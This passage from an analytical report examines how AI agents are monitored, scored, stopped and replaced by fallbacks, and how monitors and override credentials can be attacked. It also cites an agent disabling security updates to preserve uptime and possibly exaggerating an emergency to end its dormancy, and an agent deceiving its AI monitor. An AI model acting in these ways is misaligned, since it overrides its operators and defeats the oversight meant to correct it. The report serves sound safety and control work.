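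A permanent change in conditions can also make the monitor's baseline out of date. Ericsson's drift penalty grows as a tool's recommendations move away from settings that an operator approved. If a stadium opens near a group of radio masts, the right settings for those masts may be far from the approved ones, and the tool will incur a larger penalty for recommending them.

Ericsson's performance penalty makes this worse. Sharma and colleagues intend it to measure harm, but their formula takes the size of the change in performance after the tool's action and ignores the direction:

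$$p_{\text{kpi}} = \frac{|\text{KPI}(t) - \text{KPI}_{\text{pre}}|}{\text{KPI}_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100$$

KPI stands for key performance indicator, a measure of how well the network is working. As written, the formula deducts the same ten points for a 40 per cent improvement as for a 40 per cent decline. A tool that correctly retuned the masts near the stadium could receive the same two penalties, 28 points in all, as the antenna program with the faulty update. Counting only declines would fix this part of the formula.

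The penalty for inconsistent recommendations has a related flaw. It compares a tool's latest 20 recommendations with the first of those 20, so if conditions change just after the first and the tool adapts, the other 19 may all count as inconsistent.

### One fault counted several times

A score that adds up events may stop an agent over a single problem, because one cause can produce several events. Suppose a failing database at the hospital makes five of the agent's tasks fail and sets off a burst of retries. Under Microsoft's deductions, the agent loses 125 points for the five failures and another 50 for the burst, which counts as an anomaly. The total of 175 points is nearly the width of a tier, though the fault was in another system.

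Ericsson's deduplication rule addresses part of this by applying only the largest of several penalties that follow the same action within 60 seconds and concern the same equipment. It works only if the evidence arrives within that window. Sharma and colleagues chose 60 seconds because networks commonly report their performance every 15 seconds, which leaves room for four reports. For a network that reports once a minute, they recommend 240 seconds. An operator who kept the default there might penalise the agent twice for one fault, first for the drift and then, a minute later, for the loss of performance. The equipment condition can also lead to double counting, because a change to one mast may worsen reception at its neighbour, which the rule would treat as a separate problem.

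The rule also groups events by the tool's own actions, so it would not help the hospital agent, whose five failed tasks involved five different actions but were all caused by one broken database. To group those failures, the software would have to recognise a common cause outside the agent, for example by checking whether other users of the database had failures at the same time.

### Penalties that spread to dependent tools

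In Ericsson's design, a tool can lose points without any event of its own. When one tool's score falls by $P_0$ points, each tool that depends on it loses

$$\Delta S = P_0\,\gamma^{h}$$

where $h$ is the number of steps between them and $\gamma$ is a damping factor, 0.5 by default. The loss halves at each step and ends after the third, so tools one, two and three steps away lose a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original penalty. When the antenna program loses 18 points, a program that uses its recommendations to divide up network capacity loses nine. That program falls from 95 to 86 and remains trusted.

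Lowering a tool's score when the tools it depends on are penalized makes sense, because a sound tool can produce bad outputs from bad inputs. But the lower score doesn't show whether that has happened. Penalties from separate sources also add up. If a tool with 95 points depends directly on three others and each of those loses 20, it loses 10 points for each, drops to 65 and comes under closer monitoring. If the original alarms were false, every penalty that spread from them is unwarranted.

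Sharma and colleagues tested the mechanism in 200 simulated runs. It restricted 91.7 per cent of the affected tools, and 68.3 per cent of the tools it restricted were affected. They counted a tool as affected if its output was at least 15 per cent worse than it would have been with sound inputs, or if they had given it a fault directly. They gave these secondary faults at random to tools that a penalty had reached, with a probability of 0.3 for each tool. The 68.3 per cent therefore depends partly on the probability they chose, and a real network with fewer secondary faults would have more wrongly restricted tools.

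When the damping factor was small, from 0.1 to 0.3, about 37 per cent of the restrictions were false. Larger values, from 0.7 to 0.9, let penalties spread further and lowered that share to between 19.5 and 25.2 per cent. But they also affected two to three times as many tools, so the number of wrongly affected tools rose. Multiplying the published figures gives roughly 0.07 to 0.11 wrongly affected tools per event with weak spreading and about 0.13 with strong spreading. For an operator who has to replace stopped tools, this number matters more than the percentage.

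### When a whole fleet stops at once

The estimate of ten false stops a day among 1,000 agents assumes that the mistakes occur independently. If all the agents share one monitor, the same 1 per cent rate could mean 99 days without a false stop and one day on which all 1,000 stop. A company that can easily cover for ten missing agents may be unable to cover for all 1,000, so the average rate is a poor measure of the risk.

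A change of model could cause such a day. AgentCity compares each agent with its own last 20 tasks, so a harmless update that altered the style of a model's answers might make every agent built on it look abnormal on the same morning. Requiring two scoring models to agree would not prevent this, since both would detect the new style. The requirement gives better protection against a fault in one scoring model. If a supplier changed that model so that it flagged everything, an agent would still freeze only if the other model flagged it too, so freezes would depend on the other model alone.

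Ruan and Zhang recommend running agents on models from several suppliers so that one compromised model cannot affect them all. This also limits false dormancy. If three suppliers each supported a third of the fleet, a false alarm tied to one model would stop only that third. However, the operator would have to maintain and test three versions of each agent, which is a lot of work for a small organisation.

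A sound agent can be stopped if the central service that registers agents is compromised. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a system in which one service registers agents and decides which of them may contact each other. An attacker who controls part of this service can discard valid registrations, refuse permitted contacts or ignore requests from an agent's owner. Ignoring the owner's requests can gradually disable an agent, because each new authorisation to contact it uses up a single-use key and only the owner can supply more. These attacks can stop an agent even if it has behaved well and has a perfect trust score.

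Laws and colleagues compare several defences. Having a group of machines agree on every decision gives the strongest protection, but it cut the service to about 1 per cent of its original speed for the most common requests. Monitoring the service's logs kept about 95 per cent of the original speed, and auditing kept about 85 per cent. In an audit, test agents send requests to check that the service answers them correctly. These requests are meant to expose a dishonest service, but they would also reveal an honest one that had broken. If a gate refuses a request it should certainly allow, staff can suspect the gate before investigating a thousand agents.

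### Stops that someone provokes

An attacker who can't take over an agent may still benefit from getting it stopped. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that human oversight of AI systems is itself a target. It lists denial of service among the threats, and criminals seeking a ransom and hostile governments among the possible attackers. Staff who can shut a system down may also face bribes or threats. Attackers have more reason to force a stop when it is easier to trigger and does more damage.

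AgentCity halts the whole mission, including agents that nobody suspects, if three freezes occur within 20 minutes, so a few false alarms can stop every agent on it. (Another passage requires more than three freezes.) Ruan and Zhang admit that this rule invites denial of service. Someone who could provoke three plausible anomalies in that time would halt the mission without any single event looking like an attack.

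The rule could also halt missions when there is no attacker. Suppose the agents on a mission produce 200 sound outputs in 20 minutes. If the two scoring models always agreed, they would freeze an agent on 2.28 per cent of those outputs, and the chance of at least three freezes would be about 84 per cent. If the models' mistakes were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 6,000. Ruan and Zhang have not measured which case is closer to the truth, so nobody can yet say whether the rule is usable.

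They propose three remedies. The number of freezes needed for a halt would rise with an agent's reputation $\rho$, on a scale from 0 to 1000:

$$3 + \left\lfloor \frac{3\rho}{1000} \right\rfloor$$

An agent with a reputation of 900 would need five freezes to trigger a halt. This makes an established agent harder to stop, but it gives the same leeway to a sleeper with a good reputation. The formula also sets a separate threshold for each agent, but a halt affects the mission. A builder therefore has to decide whose reputation applies when three different agents freeze.

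Another remedy doubles the counting window after each halt that reviewers clear, from 20 minutes to 40 and then 80. This seems more likely to help an attacker halt the mission repeatedly than to prevent it, though Ruan and Zhang expect the opposite. Three freezes 15 minutes apart span 30 minutes, so they would fit inside a 40-minute window but not a 20-minute one. Requiring more freezes for a halt, or shortening the window, would make a second halt harder to provoke.

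Finally, human reviewers could mark a freeze as a false alarm, which removes it from the count and spares the agent's reputation. This is the most useful of the three, but it prevents a halt only if the reviewers decide before the third freeze, and the agent still has to restart its interrupted task. If reviewers find that the agent needed clearer instructions, they can amend them, but the agent still loses 20 points of reputation for what may have been the mistake of whoever wrote them. Ruan and Zhang plan to test reputation-based thresholds and false-alarm reviews but report no results for them.

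Another possible remedy builds on Ericsson's rule of counting penalties with a common cause only once. If three freezes trace back to the same outside message, the gate could count them as one and block the sender while the rest of the mission continues. An attacker could respond by using several senders, but would then need to make them look unconnected.

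## Keeping a critical service running while its agent is dormant

The harm from stopping an agent, whether the stop is mistaken or justified, depends on what happens to its work afterwards. Suppose the gate stops an online shop's refund agent on a Friday evening. Customers wait until Monday for their money and some complain, but the shop avoids a weekend of wrong payments. By contrast, an agent that balances a power network adjusts the output of power stations so that supply matches demand. If it stops and nothing replaces it, the gap between supply and demand grows until protective equipment cuts customers off.

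Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping, and fail-operational if it has to keep working despite the fault. The refund service can stop, but the power network has to keep running. The hospital's appointment service falls between the two. Losing online booking for ten minutes at three in the morning matters very little, but a week without reminders means missed appointments, and a Monday without booking may delay urgent treatment. An operator therefore needs to know how long each service can run without its agent.

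### Safe states

Perez shows that stopping can be dangerous in older technologies too. Pressing the stop button on an escalator is usually safe, although a sudden halt can injure riders. In a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release of material that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a set order, and the law requires them to do it safely. On a railway, halting one train affects others on the network.

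A safe state for an agent therefore has to specify what the service does as well as what the agent may not do. Dormancy ensures only that the agent has no privileges on live systems. At the hospital, a safe state might also mean that online booking stays open with its last good settings, a simple program sends the reminders, and the technician on call has acknowledged an alert.

### The expected cost of stopping

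Suppose the monitor flags the hospital agent on a Monday morning, and staff need four hours to find out whether it is faulty. Let $p$ be the probability that it is faulty, $H$ the harm a faulty agent would do in those four hours, and $O$ the harm of running the service without the agent. A stop saves the hospital $H - O$ if the agent is faulty and costs it $O$ if the agent is sound. It is worthwhile when

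$$p\,(H-O) > (1-p)\,O$$

which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{O}{H}$$

The figures in this example are invented. A faulty agent would do £60,000 of harm in four hours. The outage would cost £24,000 without a fallback, or £2,400 with a simple reminder program and two clerks taking bookings by phone. The hospital could also withdraw only the agent's restart privilege, which would prevent 90 per cent of the harm and cost £1,000 in slower repairs. The last column assumes a 15 per cent chance that the agent is faulty.

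| Choice | Cost if the agent is sound | Cost if it is faulty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it working | £0 | £60,000 | £9,000 |
| Stop it, no fallback | £24,000 | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| Stop it, with fallback | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Withdraw restarts only | £1,000 | £7,000 | £1,900 |

With a fallback, a full stop becomes better than doing nothing when the probability of a fault passes 4 per cent, rather than 40 per cent. Between those thresholds, a hospital should prefer a full stop to leaving the agent working only if it has a fallback. Withdrawing only the restart privilege is slightly better than a full stop until the probability of a fault passes about 23 per cent.

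If $O$ is greater than $H$, no amount of suspicion justifies stopping the agent completely. A power company with no fallback may be in this position, because an agent that runs a few stations badly could do less harm than having nothing in control. The company therefore has to build a fallback before it puts the agent in charge.

Sharma and colleagues advise operators to intervene earlier in safety-critical services. They suggest monitoring a tool more closely when its score falls below 85 instead of 70, and restricting it to read-only access below 70 instead of 50. For services that can tolerate interruptions, they suggest 60 and 40. Intervening earlier makes sense if faults do more harm in safety-critical services than in others but outages don't. Usually both do more harm, so the right thresholds depend on how harmful a fault is relative to an outage. Without a working fallback, restricting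 a tool earlier could make a safety-critical service less safe.

Concern about outages can also become an excuse for never stopping a system. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. The incidents came from a database of harms, which is unlikely to include many systems that people stopped in time or without good reason. The figure therefore shows that missed stops are common among harmful incidents, but not that they are more common than unnecessary stops.

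### Falling back on the last safe setting

The simplest fallback is to use the last working configuration. In the Ericsson example, the other company's agent stops using the antenna program's recommendations and returns to its own stored configuration. This takes effect at once, and a stored configuration can't carry out hidden instructions. But the settings may be out of date. Those for an ordinary weekday could work poorly for masts near a stadium on match day.

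Staff also have to know which setting was the last safe one. In the example, the operator searches 72 hours of records and finds that the antenna program changed 12 radio cells, and that this affected three "slices", which are shares of the network reserved for particular services. The fault could have begun at any point in those 72 hours, or earlier, so undoing only the latest change might restore another bad setting. Sharma and colleagues' design traces each change to the services it affected, so that the operator can reverse the most damaging changes first.

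AWS's design applies the same idea to the agent's software. When an agent's safety score falls below a set floor, the design reduces the agent's permissions and reinstalls the last version that passed the company's tests. Reinstalling the old version would help with the hospital's faulty update if the supplier still offers the old model. It would not help against an instruction hidden in the booking form if the old version is just as likely to follow it.

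### A fixed program or a standby agent

A fixed program could restart the reminder service when it runs out of memory, up to three times an hour, and do nothing else. It uses few resources, its behaviour is predictable, and text in a log can't make it do anything new. But it can only handle faults that someone foresaw. And because the agent normally does the job, the program might not run for months and may stop working without anyone noticing.

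A standby agent can deal with unfamiliar faults. It should run on a different model from the dormant agent, preferably from a different supplier. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, full access took nearly three weeks to return. The company had 90 minutes to take one of them down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. A second agent on another Anthropic model would have covered those weeks, but only a second supplier protects a customer against losing all of one company's models.

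In *NIST RFI Response*, a Future of Life Institute submission to the US standards agency, Mallah (2026) warns that agents built on the same model can fail together. Using different models reduces this risk but does not remove it. If the hospital's standby agent reads the same log as the first agent, it may obey the same hidden instruction, so it needs an empty memory and a filtered log.

The replacement agent also needs its own privileges. As a newly registered agent in Microsoft's Standard tier, it could restart services but not change the configuration. The hospital could let it practise in shadow mode and have staff grant the missing privilege in advance for emergencies, but the hospital would then pay to run and test two agents.

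### A person who may be out of practice

A person can use judgement that a fixed program lacks, and many plans assume that someone will take over while the agent is dormant. But Mallah argues that staff lose the ability to work manually as they delegate more to agents, so an organisation may keep the authority to shut an agent down but be unable to exercise that authority. He bases this on experience with industrial automation and offers no measurements from workplaces that use AI agents.

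Ditz and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective human oversight. Overseers must understand the system and the consequences of intervening, have the power to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. A technician woken at three in the morning may fail the first three conditions because they have forgotten the order in which to restart the servers, let their password expire, and slept only two hours. The hospital could reduce the risk by having technicians do a tenth of all restarts themselves, which would keep their skills and passwords current.

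### Removing only the suspect privilege

Partial dormancy, like a narrow demotion, keeps the agent working on everything except the task in doubt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a similar principle called graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail.

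The £1,900 in the table depends on a correct diagnosis. If an attacker controls the agent, withdrawing its permission to restart the service may prevent little of the harm, because the attacker can use the remaining privileges to copy patients' details from the logs. Stopping the agent completely is then the better choice, even though it costs more when the agent turns out to be sound.

An operator can use several fallbacks in turn. At the hospital, the fixed program could take over within seconds, a technician within half an hour and the standby agent by morning. Each needs its own route to the tools. AWS's emergency stop, for example, installs a single rule that makes the gateway refuse every tool call, usually within seconds. That rule would also stop a standby agent or repair program that works through the same gateway.

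### Voting between monitors

A better monitor reduces the harm from both errors, and operators can sometimes build one by combining several ordinary ones. Industrial plants have long done this with safety sensors. For example, three sensors measure the same pressure, and the plant shuts down only if at least two read too high. One broken sensor therefore can't cause a shutdown by itself or prevent a necessary one.

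If each of three monitors raises a false alarm with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is

$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3$$

The same formula gives the detection rate if $f$ is replaced with the probability of catching a real fault. The results below are for monitors that each have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and catch 90 per cent of faults.

| Rule for stopping | False alarms | Faults detected |
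|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

Two-of-three voting improves on a single monitor in both columns. If one agent-day in 10,000 involves a compromised agent, about a quarter of the stops made by voting would be justified, compared with about 1 per cent of those made by a single monitor.

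These gains depend on the monitors making independent errors. If all three always erred together, voting would leave the rates at 1 and 90 per cent. Even if only a tenth of each monitor's false alarms came from events that set off all three, such as a power cut that makes a sound agent behave unusually, the false-alarm rate under two-of-three voting would be about 0.12 per cent, four times the rate with independent errors.

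The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend multiple independent monitors that check agents' reports against system logs. Three copies of one language model reading the same log would not be meaningfully independent. Mallah adds that an agent able to deceive people may also deceive an AI monitor, so he would use AI monitors only to supplement fixed rules. The hospital could combine a fixed limit on restarts, a language model that reviews the agent's actions, and a program that checks whether patients receive their reminders.

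Those three monitors check different things, which makes them more independent but weakens the case for making them vote. If the agent tries to open the payroll, the monitor that reads its actions may be the only one to detect it, and the other two would outvote it. Voting suits faults that every monitor should be able to detect. A severe event that one monitor can establish with near certainty should stop the agent without a vote.

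The operator also has to decide what happens when one monitor breaks. If either of the remaining two can stop the agent, they catch 99 per cent of faults but raise false alarms 1.99 per cent of the time. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent and detection to 81 per cent. Letting either monitor stop the agent suits the refund agent, which can stop with little disruption. Requiring both to agree is easier to justify for an agent that balances a power network, as long as someone repairs the third monitor quickly.

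### Drills

Mallah wants monitors of higher-risk agents to have the authority to stop them, not just alert a person, because an agent can act faster than a person can respond. An automatic stop needs a fallback that also starts automatically. Otherwise, if a monitor stopped the hospital's agent at three in the morning, reminders would not resume until the technician answered the phone.

A drill shows whether the fallback works. Staff stop the agent at a quiet hour, without telling the technician on call, and measure the time until the next reminder reaches a test phone. They should also practise bringing the agent back, because it has to learn what people and programs changed while it was stopped.

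The result changes the threshold. If the hospital's fallback fails half the time, the expected cost of a stop is halfway between £2,400 and £24,000, or £13,200, and the threshold rises from 4 to 22 per cent. With a 15 per cent chance of a fault, a full stop would then cost more on average than leaving the agent alone. If drills and repairs reduce the failure rate to one in five, the expected cost falls to £6,720 and the threshold to about 11 per cent, so a full stop is again cheaper on average.

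### Time limits and staggered stops

A dormancy that nobody reviews promptly can cost far more than the four-hour one in the example. If the gate stops the agent at 8 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks at the case until 8 a.m. on Monday, the fallback runs for 60 hours, which costs £36,000 at £600 an hour.

The hospital can therefore set a time limit, such as 30 minutes, for the technician to begin a review. If the limit passes, the next step should depend on why the agent stopped. If the agent tried to open the payroll, it should stay dormant while the alert goes to a manager. If it missed a heartbeat or its score was slightly low, the gate could let it read logs and open tickets again, but nothing more.

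When an operator stops many agents as a precaution, it can stagger the stops. Suppose a group of 20 hospitals hears of a possible fault in an update and has enough technicians to cover five sites. It could stop five agents and test them for four hours. If the five pass and the other 15 run the same version in the same way, those 15 need not stop. If the tests find a fault, the group can reinstall the old version everywhere.

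Staggering leaves 15 agents running a suspect version for at least four hours. That is reasonable when the suspicion is weak and the possible harm is moderate. It would be reckless if an attacker already controlled one of the agents and could reach the rest.

### An emergency override

Sometimes a service still needs an agent that the gate has stopped. An emergency override lets a person restart the agent, much as risk-adaptable access control lets operational need outweigh risk. During a flood, for example, a hospital manager may accept a 15 per cent chance of a fault to move 600 appointments in an hour.

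The override is also the credential an attacker would most want to steal, because it defeats every other safeguard. Ditz and colleagues analyse human oversight as if it were a computer system, and treat the link between overseers and the AI as a boundary where privileges increase. An attacker who impersonates an overseer gains the power to intervene. If the attacker also caused the emergency, staff will be under pressure to help.

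A sensible override would restore only named privileges, expire after an hour and alert someone who wasn't involved. Requiring two people to authorize it makes it harder to abuse, but the second person may be hard to find at night. The hospital could let one person restore the agent's restart privileges and require two to restore its privileges to change configurations.

The agent should have no part in the decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent with the goal of maximising uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. An agent with that goal might also exaggerate an emergency to end its dormancy.

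### Legal duties in Europe

The EU AI Act covers both stopping and continuity, but does not settle which takes priority. Article 14 requires that it be possible to halt a high-risk system in a safe state. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows providers to achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Perez also points to Article 26, which requires an organisation to suspend a high-risk system it uses when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk. The Act does not specify what evidence the organisation must base this decision on.

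These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, they will not cover every agent that a service depends on. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply and systems that prioritise emergency patients. The power company's agent may well qualify, but an agent that restarts a hospital's booking software probably does not.

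### Bills in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", ending the training and operation of a model and of all the modified copies they controlled. Developers would also have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

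The caveat identified the right problem but gave developers little guidance. It did not require them to find out which hospitals or power companies relied on a model, warn those users or help them keep a fallback. A developer could hardly have weighed the disruption without knowing who depended on the model.

A later California bill would put the duty on the utilities that run the service. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), they would have to let qualified staff change or override the output of automated decision systems. They would also need a safety plan for high-risk systems and would have to run those systems in a staging mode before full use. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill went to the inactive file on 28 May 2026.

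### Guidance from government agencies

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a technical standard for Australian government bodies, calls for kill switches and rollback to halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. This covers the system as well as the agent, but it depends on the last safe state still being suitable.

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. It also recommends that operators plan for failover, return to known good versions, and test their procedures for containing and recovering from a compromised agent. It doesn't specify how long a service may run without its agent or who may override a stop.

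It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Stopping by default is nearly always right for such tasks because they can wait. But the document also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where stopping by default can cause harm. An operator that goes beyond the advice and gives an agent critical work needs a tested fallback before the agent starts.
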